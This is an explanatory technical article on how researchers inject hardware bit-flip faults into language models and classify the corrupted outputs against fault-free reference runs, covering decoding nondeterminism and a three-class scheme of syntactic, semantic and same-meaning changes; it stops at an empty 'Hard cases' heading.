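# Classifying corrupted language model outputs when there is no correct answer to compare with

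## Faults, fault-free outputs and missing answer keys

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. The network holds millions or billions of numbers, and the hardware that computes with them occasionally makes a mistake. For example, a particle can strike a chip and change a bit, which makes a number in the calculation wrong. Usually the text is unaffected. Sometimes it becomes nonsense, and sometimes it stays fluent but a figure or recommendation in it changes.

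Researchers who study such faults want to sort the corrupted outputs by type and severity. They can check the answer to an arithmetic problem against an answer key, but much of what people ask of language models has no key, because a good summary or piece of advice can be worded in many ways. So researchers compare the corrupted output with the fault-free output, which is the text the same model writes for the same prompt and settings when no fault occurs. Engineers also call this the golden output.

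### Writing one token at a time

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then selects one and adds it to the text. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. It selects "all" and computes new probabilities for the longer text, where "the" is now the most likely next token at 0.77. The model repeats these steps until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

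The rule for choosing among the candidates is the decoding method. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. In the notation of Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on natural language processing, the token at step *t* is

$$y_t = \arg\max_{w \in \mathcal{V}} \; p_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the tokens already written, 𝒱 is the vocabulary and *θ* the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Each token costs one forward pass, a single run of the calculation through all the network's layers. The main alternative is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so that one prompt can yield different texts on different occasions.

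*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes how a model first processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token, in a stage called prefill, and then generates the remaining tokens one by one. Real systems keep intermediate results for the earlier text in a key-value cache, which every later pass reads instead of recomputing them. A fault can therefore affect later text through a wrong token, which becomes part of the context for everything that follows, or through a wrong cache entry, which can cause errors in later passes even while the visible words are still correct.

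*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first route in a school mathematics problem. A fault changed a "+" to a "−" in the second step of the working, the later steps carried the error forward, and the final answer was wrong. In the same experiments, the models sometimes recovered from a wrong token in the working and still reached the right answer.

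### Soft errors in computation and in memory

A soft error is a temporary hardware fault that corrupts data without damaging the device. *FT2*, a conference talk by Sun, Zhu and colleagues, describes one common cause. Cosmic rays produce neutrons, and when a neutron hits the silicon, the resulting pulse of current flips a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Electrical noise and low operating voltages can also flip bits. The error may disappear when the program runs again, which makes it hard to track down.

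How often bits flip depends heavily on the hardware. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compiles typical bit error rates (the share of bits that are wrong) of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for data-centre memory with error correction, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for memory on the processor chip at normal voltage, and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for systems exposed to radiation. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights occupies about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits. It would have about a 90% chance of containing no wrong bits at a rate of 10⁻¹², but would contain more than a thousand at 10⁻⁸.

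Experimenters distinguish computation faults from memory faults. In a computation fault, a bit flip corrupts a single value once, during the arithmetic. The value might be an activation, one of the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. In a memory fault, the flip corrupts a stored weight, which affects every pass that uses the weight until its correct value is restored.

The two kinds of fault spread differently inside the network. A layer multiplies a grid of activations, with one row for each token, by a grid of weights. When Sun and colleagues corrupted a single weight, one column of the layer's output went wrong, giving every token one wrong value, and the error then spread to the entire output of the next layer. When they corrupted a single computed value instead, the error spread along one row, and in their example the next step, normalisation, removed it by rescaling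 the numbers.

The difference between computation faults and memory faults also appears in the results. Huang and colleagues note that if a computation fault leaves the current token unchanged, generation normally continues unaffected unless the fault has also corrupted the cache. A faulty weight keeps affecting later computations. Their three models averaged 42.43% accuracy without faults on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The average fell to 40.18% with one computation fault during prefill and to 38.23% with one memory fault.

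Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits that let it repair one flipped bit in a memory word, but not two. Sun and colleagues therefore flipped two bits at a time in the weights, assuming the hardware would correct a single flip. Huang and colleagues mostly flipped one bit, because not every GPU (the type of processor that runs most language models) protects all of its memory this way.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

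Many language models store their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16. According to *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020), the format allots eight bits to the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and eight to the significand, which holds its digits. The significand's leading bit takes no storage, so seven bits remain for the fraction, and the last of the sixteen is the sign. For ordinary numbers the value is

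$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{F}{128}\right)$$

with *s* the sign bit, *E* the exponent bits read as a whole number and *F* the fraction bits read the same way. Here is 0.5 with two different bits flipped:

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 01111110 | 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Top exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11111110 | 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
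| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0 | 01111110 | 0000001 | 0.50390625 |

In the original, *E* is 126 and the scale is 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit raises *E* to 254 and the scale to 2¹²⁷. Flipping the lowest fraction bit adds one part in 128, or about 0.8%.

Flipping the top exponent bit can make a small number huge, but in a number of 2 or more that bit is already 1, so the flip shrinks the value to almost zero. Between 1 and 2, the flip produces an exponent of all ones, which the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number", the marker for an undefined result. FP16, another 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits. In the *FT2* talk's FP16 examples, the flip turns 0.01673 into 1096 and 1.586 into not-a-number. The shorter exponent limits how far a value can jump, and Sun and colleagues found models more vulnerable in BF16 than in FP16, as did Huang and colleagues.

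Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, measured how the effect of a bit flip depends on its position in a 32-bit register, which holds values that GPU instructions work on. Flips in the low-order bits silently altered the output in fewer than 1% of runs. The rate reached 24.2% for the top exponent bit on the Llama 3.2 models. In one run they traced, a flip in that bit changed a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, which dominated the sum that used it next.

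### A fault-injection experiment

Soft errors are too rare and too hard to catch for researchers to sit and wait for them, so they cause them on purpose. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues on generated text, one trial goes roughly like this:

1. The model answers a prompt with no fault, under greedy decoding, and the researchers keep the result.
2. A program picks a fault at random. It chooses a block of the network, a layer in that block, a position in the layer's grid of numbers and the bit or bits to flip. For a computation fault it also chooses which token the model will be generating when the fault strikes.
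3. The model answers the same prompt again, this time with the fault. For a computation fault, a small piece of code attached to the layer alters its output in passing. For a memory fault, the program flips two bits of a weight beforehand and flips them back afterwards, so that the next trial starts from a healthy model.
4. The researchers compare the new result with the clean one, or with an answer key if the task has one.

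Researchers then repeat the trial with another fault. Sun and colleagues ran between 500 and 3,000 trials for each prompt and more than 13 million in all, which took about 4,800 hours of GPU time. Even that is a small sample, because each trial tests one location and a large model has billions or trillions of them. The researchers therefore chose locations at random and used the results to estimate the rest. They sampled only the linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up 94% of the computation in one 7-billion-weight model.

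The comparison makes sense only if the clean run is repeatable. With sampling, two clean runs could differ by chance, so nobody could tell whether the fault or the sampling caused a difference. Huang and colleagues therefore turned sampling off and wrote greedy decoding into their injection tool by hand.

One random flip per run is also a simplification. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated defects in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU. About half of the resulting wrong values were zeros, and less than 40% of the values with ordinary bit flips had exactly one wrong bit. These were permanent defects, which recur whenever the program uses the faulty circuit, so the percentages do not apply directly to soft errors. They are still a good reason not to treat a single flip as representative of all hardware faults. Wen and colleagues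 instead flipped bits throughout the weights at a chosen error rate, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, with ten trials per setting.

### Three outcomes

Reliability engineers traditionally sort the trials into three groups. A masked fault has no effect on the output. A silent data corruption alters the output without a crash or warning, though studies differ on how much the output must change to count. In a detected unrecoverable error, the fault crashes the program or triggers an error check that cannot repair the damage.

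Chai and colleagues count a change in any single token as a corruption. Across six small models, they found that an average of 21.7% of runs with one flipped bit crashed or produced corrupted text. With eight flipped bits, the share was 85.6%. Most of the extra failures were crashes, and the researchers suspect that many of those runs would have produced corrupted text if they had finished.

Crashes are common in this study because the flips landed in GPU registers, which may hold memory addresses instead of quantities. A wrong address often points to memory the program isn't allowed to access. Even flips in the low-order bits, which hardly ever altered the text, stopped the program in about 17% of runs. Experiments that alter only weights and activations miss most of these crashes. A wrong address can also corrupt the output without causing a crash. Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent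 corruptions to their source and found that 89% began with a wrong number, while in the other 11% the program read or wrote in the wrong place.

Only silent corruptions leave an altered text to classify, and these texts vary widely. *Resilience assessment of machine learning applications under hardware faults* (Agarwal, 2023), an early study of language models under such faults, reported both semantically and syntactically incorrect outputs.

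### The fault-free output is not an answer key

A reference answer is one that somebody knows to be correct independently of the model. In an example from the *FT2* talk, the model reads a passage about schools in the Australian state of Victoria and has to say how many full-time teachers there are. The reference answer is 63,519, and the fault-free output is "Victoria has about 63,519 full-time teachers." With one fault, the model writes "The number of full-time teachers in Victoria is 63,519", which has the same content in different words. With another fault, it answers 1548, which the passage gives as the number of public schools.

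Here, comparing an output with the fault-free output gives the same result as comparing it with the correct answer, because the fault-free output is correct. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ensured this in *FT2*, the paper behind the talk, by using only prompts that the model answers correctly without faults. Without such a filter, the two comparisons can easily disagree. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model that Huang and colleagues tested solved 13.07% without faults. Its fault-free output is therefore wrong for most of the problems, and a fault that leaves that output unchanged preserves a mistake. Faults can also improve results. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Sun and colleagues saw scores rise under computation faults.

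Some tasks have a reference text, but an output can differ from it and still be correct. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Natural Language Generation* course arrange tasks from less to more open-ended. Translation and summarisation are near the less open-ended end, where the input mostly determines the right output, and story generation is at the other. Even a translation has more than one good wording, so Sun and colleagues scored translations and summaries by how much they overlapped with a reference text, then divided the average score under faults by the average score without them. That ratio measures how much quality fell overall, but it doesn't show what happened to any particular summary.

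There may be no reference text for a story or for advice to a nervous job applicant. The fault-free output is useful here because a clean run is available for any prompt. Suppose the clean output contains advice to arrive early, and the disturbed output contains advice to prepare two questions for the interviewer. Comparing them shows that the fault changed the advice, but not whether it made the advice worse. Both suggestions are sound, and if the clean output had contained advice to lie about past jobs, the disturbed output would be the better answer.

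## Deciding whether a fault changed the output

Researchers have adopted several rules for what counts as a change when they compare a disturbed output with a fault-free one. The same output can count as a silent data corruption under one rule and a masked fault under another.

### Three rules

Chai and colleagues use the strictest rule, which counts any changed token as a silent data corruption. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*. They flipped bits in 1 to 256 of a layer's output values while models solved mathematics problems or answered questions about a passage, then compared each token sequence with the one from a clean run. They point out that this tests whether the text changed, not whether it is correct.

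The token rule needs no answer key, and a program can apply it to any task, but it counts a harmless synonym as much as a wrong date. It also detects the effects of very small disturbances. Most of the faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected left the text unchanged, but some changed it by altering only the low-order fraction bits of a number. Part of the damage spread through the key-value cache, and fewer outputs changed when the researchers turned the cache off.

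For mathematics and multiple-choice tasks, Sun and colleagues judge a run only by its final answer, ignoring the wording and the working. They call the run masked if that answer matches the reference answer, and a silent data corruption if it does not. For translations, summaries and questions about a passage, they do not label individual outputs. They use only the average score with faults divided by the average score without them, so 0.98 means a drop of 2%. They criticise the earlier study by Agarwal for relying on strict word-for-word matching and a similarity score, which they think can miss whether the meaning is right.

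### One example under each rule

Suppose a model summarises a ferry company's notice, and the reference summary is "The last ferry leaves at 9 pm." The table shows three invented outputs, one fault-free and two with faults. The overlap is the share of each output's seven words that also appear in the reference. For texts of equal length, this equals ROUGE-1, one of the measures Sun and colleagues used for summaries.

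| | Output | Token rule | Final-answer rule | Overlap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | The last ferry departs at 9 pm. | | | 6/7 | |
| Fault A | The final boat leaves at 9 pm. | Corrupted | Masked | 5/7 | 0.83 |
| Fault B | The last ferry leaves at 10 pm. | Corrupted | Corrupted | 6/7 | 1.00 |

Fault A leaves the time correct, but the score drops by 17% because "final boat" does not match the reference. Fault B would leave a passenger stranded, but the score does not drop because the output loses a matching "9" and happens to gain a matching "leaves". Averaging over many summaries reduces the effect of such coincidences, but it doesn't make the score sensitive to the one word that matters.

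The same disagreement appears in real data. Some models contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small gate layer that selects which experts process each token. Sun and colleagues flipped bits only in the gate layers of such a model while it translated German into English. The selection of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and in 47.4% of those, at least one token of the translation changed. Under the token rule, at least 37% of all runs were therefore silent data corruptions. Yet the average translation score fell by only 2.1% on BLEU and 1.8% on chrF++, which both measure overlap with a reference translation.

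Corruption rates from different studies cannot be compared directly, because studies measure corruption in different ways. With one fault per run, Chai and colleagues found a rate of 21.7%, which is a share of runs and includes crashes. Sun and colleagues found an average performance loss of 2.28%, which is a relative drop in a score. The two teams also injected their faults in different places. Given these differences, the gap between the figures doesn't show that the models in the first study are ten times as fragile.

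### What Chai and colleagues counted

Chai and colleagues tested two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, all with at most about 3 billion weights. They used NVBitFI, which corrupts values at the level of single GPU instructions, such as adding two numbers or loading one from memory. This is closer to the hardware than altering a layer's output, but very slow. Summarising one text took trillions of instructions, so they could not run whole test sets.

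Abnormal behaviour was measured by running each model 4,000 times with one to eight faults per run. Of the runs with one fault, 78.3% were not abnormal. Every token in those runs was unchanged, so their faults count as masked under the rule.

A separate experiment suggests how the other 21.7% divides into crashes and silent corruptions. The researchers traced 200 silent corruptions from 3,000 single faults in each model, or about 1.1% of the 18,000 runs if the count covers all six models. At that rate, about one in five single-fault runs in the main experiment crashed, and about one in a hundred finished with altered text. Their tests of individual bit positions also produced more crashes than silent corruptions. For bits in the middle of a register, 17% to 33% of flips stopped the program, and 0.3% to 1.15% silently changed the text.

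Even under the strictest rule, the corruption rate can be about 1% in one experiment and more than 37% in another. The result also depends on where the fault occurs. In Chai and colleagues' study, faults in whole-number instructions, which often calculate memory addresses, mostly caused crashes. Floating-point instructions, which do the model's arithmetic, accounted for 59% of the silent corruptions.

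The same study also uses a version of the final-answer rule. For tasks with a right answer, the researchers picked one sample that the model consistently answered correctly without faults, then counted how often it still answered correctly with faults. Any wrong answer must therefore be a change for the worse.

### Right and wrong answers, with and without the fault

Without such a filter, the fault-free and faulted answers can each be right or wrong, which makes four cases. In the invented example below, the problem is 17 × 6 and the answer key gives 102. The case where both answers are wrong has two rows because those answers can be the same or different.

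| Fault-free answer | Faulted answer | Compared with the fault-free answer | Compared with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (102) | Right (102) | Unchanged | Masked |
| Right (102) | Wrong (112) | Changed | Corrupted |
| Wrong (96) | Right (102) | Changed | Masked |
| Wrong (96) | Wrong (96) | Unchanged | Corrupted |
| Wrong (96) | Wrong (92) | Changed | Corrupted |

Comparing an output with the correct answer and comparing it with the fault-free output give different results when the fault corrects a wrong answer, and when the model gives the same wrong answer with and without the fault. Read literally, Sun and colleagues' definition counts the unchanged wrong answer as a silent data corruption, even though the fault had no visible effect. They divide their reported results by the fault-free accuracy, which corrects for this in the average but not in individual runs.

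Averages have a blind spot of their own. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between repaired and spoiled answers:

$$A_{\text{faulted}} - A_{\text{clean}} = P(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - P(\text{right} \to \text{wrong})$$

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without faults. If faults make 30 of those answers wrong and 20 of the wrong answers right, accuracy falls only from 60% to 59%, although 50 answers have switched. Any of the other 380 wrong answers could also have changed to a different wrong answer without affecting accuracy.

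Faults raise the score if they correct more answers than they spoil, as computation faults did for Sun and colleagues on TruthfulQA. Averaged over all models and fault types, performance on the test changed by only 0.04%. They note that conventional neural networks get worse under faults, but don't explain the improvement. One plausible explanation is that the model doesn't write an answer in these multiple-choice tests, but scores each option, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. A small disturbance can therefore move the right option above a wrong one that was slightly ahead. The researchers used a version of the test with only 100 questions, so a few close calls could change the result noticeably.

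Huang and colleagues also recorded a few tiny increases in accuracy. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, one model's accuracy rose from 73.68% to 73.70% when memory faults occurred after the first token. The first token determines the answer in such tests, and the researchers attribute these fluctuations to noise in the step that extracts the answer from the text.

They also warn that accuracy reveals little about faults when the model is weak. On XCOPA, a commonsense test with two options per question that includes languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, their three models averaged 55.72% without faults, not far above guessing, and faults barely changed the score. Suppose a fault replaces the model's answer with a coin toss in 20% of runs. A model that is normally right 85% of the time drops to 78%, but one that is right 55% of the time drops only to 54%. Comparing each answer with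 the fault-free one would show that the fault changed 10% of the answers in both models.

### Clean runs can differ too

Comparing with the fault-free output assumes that there is only one, and greedy decoding ought to ensure that. In practice it often doesn't.

The variation starts with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives a sum that also rounds down to 1.

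The order of the additions depends mostly on how many other requests the server is handling. Horace He explains why in Thinking Machines Lab's post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

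Yuan and colleagues emphasize parallel execution, in which the order of operations can depend on how the GPU schedules its threads. The Thinking Machines Lab post quotes their explanation and disputes it. In the post's test, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time. According to the post, a typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. If the post is right, researchers running fault-injection experiments can repeat a clean run exactly, provided they control the machine and keep the batch the same. Yuan and colleagues' measurements don't contradict this, because they compared different configurations and did not repeat the same one.

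A rounding difference alters the text when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" and the text continued from that word.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. One was a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. In BF16, its texts diverged between configurations on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 fraction bits instead of 7, they diverged on 2.2%. The model's BF16 accuracy on MATH500 had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across the configurations, but individual answers can switch between right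 and wrong without changing the average much. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation was about nine points, and response length typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For the two models without long reasoning, it varied by only about 120 and 210 tokens.

In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, at 1,000 tokens per answer. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After giving Feynman's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". *LLM-42* (2026), which presents a system for making text generation repeatable, describes a similar pattern. It reports that the next token is nearly always the same as long as two runs have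 agreed so far, and that most of the divergence comes after the first mismatch.

Since no text appeared more than 78 times, two of the Feynman answers picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time. Anyone who kept one answer as the golden output and applied the token rule to the others would classify over 90% of them as corrupted, even though no fault had occurred.

### Making the clean run repeatable

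One solution is to remove the variation. Horace He wrote replacement GPU programs that add up numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, and with these, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The replacements are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved attention program. LMSYS has since built the approach into SGLang, its software for running language models. LLM-42 generates tokens the fast way, checks them afterwards and goes back to redo any that fail.

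Higher precision also helps. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for greedy decoding, but it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before use. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

However, changing the precision also changes what a flipped bit does, so fault injection results in FP32 may not carry over to a model that normally runs in BF16. LayerCast keeps the stored weights in BF16, so it would preserve the effects of memory faults in the weights but not those of computation faults. Fixing the order of additions avoids this problem because the numbers stay in their usual format.

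Deciding whether a fault changed the output is easier in most fault-injection studies than on a public server, because the researchers decide what runs on the machine. Huang and colleagues promise reproducible outputs only for their own settings and hardware. Sun and colleagues used two types of GPU, and the models' fault-free scores differed by less than 0.03% between them. Scores that close don't guarantee identical texts, as the MATH500 results show, so a fault-free output from one type of GPU is not a safe comparison for a faulted run on another.

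### Subtracting the clean variation

Where exact repeats are impossible or impractical, researchers can measure how often clean runs differ from each other and subtract that rate from the rate for faulty runs. Suppose they store one clean output for each prompt, then run every prompt again with and without a fault. If 6% of the clean repeats and 7% of the faulty ones differ from the stored text, the simplest estimate is that the fault changed about 1% of the runs.

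A slightly more careful version allows for runs in which both things happen. Let *b* be the share of clean repeats that differ, *o* the share of faulted runs that differ, and *f* the share that the fault alone would change. If rounding and the fault act independently, a text stays the same only when neither changes it, so 1 − *o* = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*), and

$$f = \frac{o - b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.07 - 0.06}{1 - 0.06} \approx 0.011$$

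The result is still about 1%, but independence is a strong assumption. A prompt on which two tokens are nearly tied is sensitive to both rounding and small faults. If rounding and the fault tend to change the same runs, the fault changes more than 1% of runs, because some of the runs it changes would have differed anyway. In the extreme case, the fault alone would have changed all 7%.

The estimate also requires many runs. With 1,000 clean repeats and 1,000 faulted runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so an increase of one point could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take nearly 19,000 runs of each kind, and more if many of them share a prompt.

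Subtraction works only when clean variation is fairly rare. If 92% of clean repeats already differ, as in the Feynman experiment, a fault that would change 1% of texts on its own raises the total only to 92.08%. That increase is too small to detect with any realistic number of runs. A looser rule, such as comparing only the stated place of birth, would help because far fewer clean runs would differ.

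The same problem arises in training, where a fault can slightly change the course of training. *TrainSDC* (2026) compares the final deviation with a "fault-free envelope", the amount of deviation expected without a fault. In a model with 135 million weights, the final deviation was consistently outside this envelope after faults in the part of the attention mechanism that determines which earlier tokens are relevant. Many other faults caused large deviations that shrank as training continued.

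Subtraction cannot label individual texts. Of 1,000 faulted runs in the invented example, 70 differ from the stored output, and the fault caused roughly 10 of those differences, but researchers cannot tell from the comparison which 10. To sort corrupted texts by type, they need a clean run that repeats exactly.

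## Three classes: malformed, changed in meaning, same in meaning

Once a repeatable clean run has shown that a fault altered the output, researchers can classify the change. This is simple for an image classifier, because the only possible corruption is a different label. In the thesis mentioned earlier, Agarwal found that faults made image models misclassify objects, while language models could make errors in form or meaning. Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023) sorted the corrupted outputs of five language models into three classes: syntactically incorrect, semantically incorrect and semantically correct.

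### The 2023 study

The team at the University of British Columbia injected faults with its own tool, LLTFI. According to the project's web page, *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults*, the tool first converts a trained model to ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and then to LLVM IR, a low-level form of a program made up of simple instructions such as adding two numbers. While the model runs, LLTFI corrupts a value in one of these instructions. Older tools such as TensorFI alter the output of a whole operation, such as a matrix multiplication. This assumes that every hardware fault reaches that output, but many don't. In a comparison on six machine-learning programs, TensorFI underestimated their reliability under single bit flips by a factor of 3.5 on average.

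In *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults*, the blogger monkemanx (2026) summarises experiments on language models in which researchers ran more than 210,000 trials. In each trial, they flipped a single bit in a floating-point instruction on a CPU, choosing the layer, instruction and bit position at random. They left out faults in stored weights and caches because error-correcting memory usually repairs those. They also left out faults in the logic that decides which instruction runs next, which usually crash the program. After each run, they converted the model's output into readable text and compared it with the fault-free output.

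The output changed in 0.2% to 1.9% of trials, averaging about 0.9%, which would be roughly 1,900 altered outputs. Flips in the high exponent bits caused most of these changes. The rate varied with the input even within one model, and question answering was generally more vulnerable than filling in a missing word.

| Task | Model | What the corrupted outputs looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | T5 | Paraphrases, subtle changes of meaning, mixed languages |
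| Code completion | CodeBERT | Java code that was invalid, or valid with the wrong logic |
| Medical question answering | A BERT model for medical text | The name of the wrong protein or disease |
| Sentiment analysis | RoBERTa | The opposite sentiment label |
| Free text | GPT-2 | Incoherent text, or coherent text with a different meaning |

Agarwal and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models are "quite resilient" to such faults. Two years later, Sun and colleagues re-examined that conclusion with larger models and with faults in stored weights. GPT-2 and T5, which the 2023 study tested, both date from 2019, and models of that generation wrote a sentence or a paragraph where current ones write pages. The 0.9% is therefore a poor guide to current systems. The three classes are still more useful, because they depend on what can go wrong with a text and hardly at all on the model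 that wrote it.

UBC's page gives an example from T5, which had to translate "The House rose and observed a minute's silence" into French:

| | Output | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-free | L'Assemblée se levera et observera une minute de silence | The Assembly will rise and observe a minute's silence |
| Semantically correct | Le Parlement se levera et observera une minute de silence | Parliament will rise and observe a minute's silence |
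| Semantically incorrect | zaharie a eu l'occasion de s'exprimer | zaharie had the opportunity to speak |

Not every task can produce all three classes. A sentiment model like RoBERTa picks one of a few fixed labels, so it can't produce a malformed answer or a paraphrase, and any change in its output is a change of meaning. A medical model that fills in one word could in principle replace "paracetamol" with "acetaminophen", another name for the same drug, but it has far fewer chances to paraphrase than a translation model. If a study pools its tasks, the share of outputs in each class will partly reflect which tasks the researchers picked.

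### Why two numbers were not enough

The researchers measured damage with two numbers, the corruption rate and cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is a score for how close two texts are. To calculate it, a program turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. According to monkemanx, the researchers thought both measures had limitations, so they also examined the corrupted outputs for changes in form and meaning.

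The corruption rate, like any rule based on exact wording, counts the sentence about Parliament and the sentence about "zaharie" equally. Cosine similarity should separate those two, but it can be high even when an important detail has changed. "Take the tablets with food" and "Take the tablets without food" have the same topic and nearly the same words, so their similarity score may be high.

Sun and colleagues' later criticism of these measures therefore partly repeats what the 2023 researchers had said about their own work. The criticism applies to the rates those researchers reported, but not to their classes, which came from reading the outputs.

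### An ordered test

The scheme works as a short procedure for any output that differs from the fault-free one:

1. Check whether the output is well formed for the kind of text the task requires. If it isn't, label it syntactic corruption.
2. If it is well formed, compare its meaning with that of the fault-free output. If the meaning differs, label it semantic corruption.
3. If the meaning is the same, label it same in meaning.

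The definitions need some care. In monkemanx's summary, the syntactically incorrect class covers "nonsensical or malformed" output, but nonsense can have perfect grammar. "The teacup has voted for Tuesday" is a well-formed English sentence. If evaluators may call it malformed because it is absurd, they are already judging meaning in step 1, and two of them could easily put the same output in different classes. It is cleaner to define the classes like this:

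- Syntactic corruption is output that breaks the rules of its language or format, whatever it seems to mean.
- Semantic corruption is output that follows those rules but differs in meaning from the fault-free output. Grammatical nonsense belongs here.
- Output is the same in meaning if it follows the rules and only the wording differs.

Two statements have the same meaning if neither could be true while the other is false. Two instructions have the same meaning if following either leads to the same actions, and two programs have the same meaning if they give the same result for every permitted input.

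The classification is relative to the fault-free output, so the name "semantically correct" is slightly misleading. The English sentence in UBC's example is in the past tense, but T5's fault-free French is in the future. The version with "Le Parlement" repeats that mistake and still counts as semantically correct. If a fault had led the model to write "L'Assemblée s'est levée et a observé une minute de silence", which has the right tense, the test would label it semantic corruption even though it would be the best translation.

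The form check should also be relative to the fault-free output, counting only defects that the fault-free output doesn't have. "Levera" lacks an accent (it should be "lèvera"), so a strict check would reject the fault-free translation along with the faulted one.

Even with that rule, UBC's semantically incorrect example is debatable. It starts with "zaharie", which looks like a name without its capital letter, and a French sentence should start with a capital in any case. A strict evaluator would stop at step 1 and call it syntactic corruption. The researchers evidently considered the lost meaning more important than the missing capital, and most readers would probably agree, but the ordered test has no step for weighing the two.

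### Why form is sharp for code and vague for prose

For code, the three classes are easy to tell apart. Suppose the fault-free output is a Java function that calculates the cost of an order, and its last line is `return price * quantity;`. Here are three ways in which a fault might change that line:

| Faulted line | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `return price * ;` | The compiler rejects it | Syntactic corruption |
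| `return price + quantity;` | It runs and returns the wrong cost | Semantic corruption |
| `return quantity * price;` | It runs and returns the same cost | Same in meaning |

A programming language has a written grammar, and a program called a parser uses it to accept or reject any piece of code. Two people using the same parser will always agree. They only need to say which check they used, because code can pass the parser and still fail to compile. For example, a misspelt variable name such as `quantty` fits the grammar, but the compiler rejects it because no such variable exists.

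Meaning is harder to check than form, even for code. A single test would miss the wrong line in the table if the price and the quantity were both 2, since 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are equal. More tests make this less likely, but no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same result.

Corruption affects other structured output in much the same way as code. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied three current models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software and reacting to the results. In more than 4,300 runs, they flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight and left the fault in place until the run ended. Some of the models' tool calls were malformed, meaning they didn't match the format the receiving software requires. Others were valid in form but wrong in content. In one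 example the agent misread a number, and in another it updated a transaction without justification. Agarwal and colleagues found the same division between form and meaning in much smaller models.

The agents could sometimes repair a malformed call by checking it against the tool's specification and writing a new one. They did not need a fault-free copy because the specification defines what counts as well formed.

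Prose has no such specification. Grammar books disagree with each other, and much acceptable text breaks their rules. A headline may lack a verb, a recipe may leave out articles, and a chat message may have no punctuation. The form check is still easy in extreme cases, since evaluators would agree that a page of exclamation marks is malformed as a summary and that a summary missing one comma is acceptable. In between, the result depends on how strict the evaluator is, so a study of prose should state its rule and give examples of outputs that only just passed or failed.

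### Hard cases

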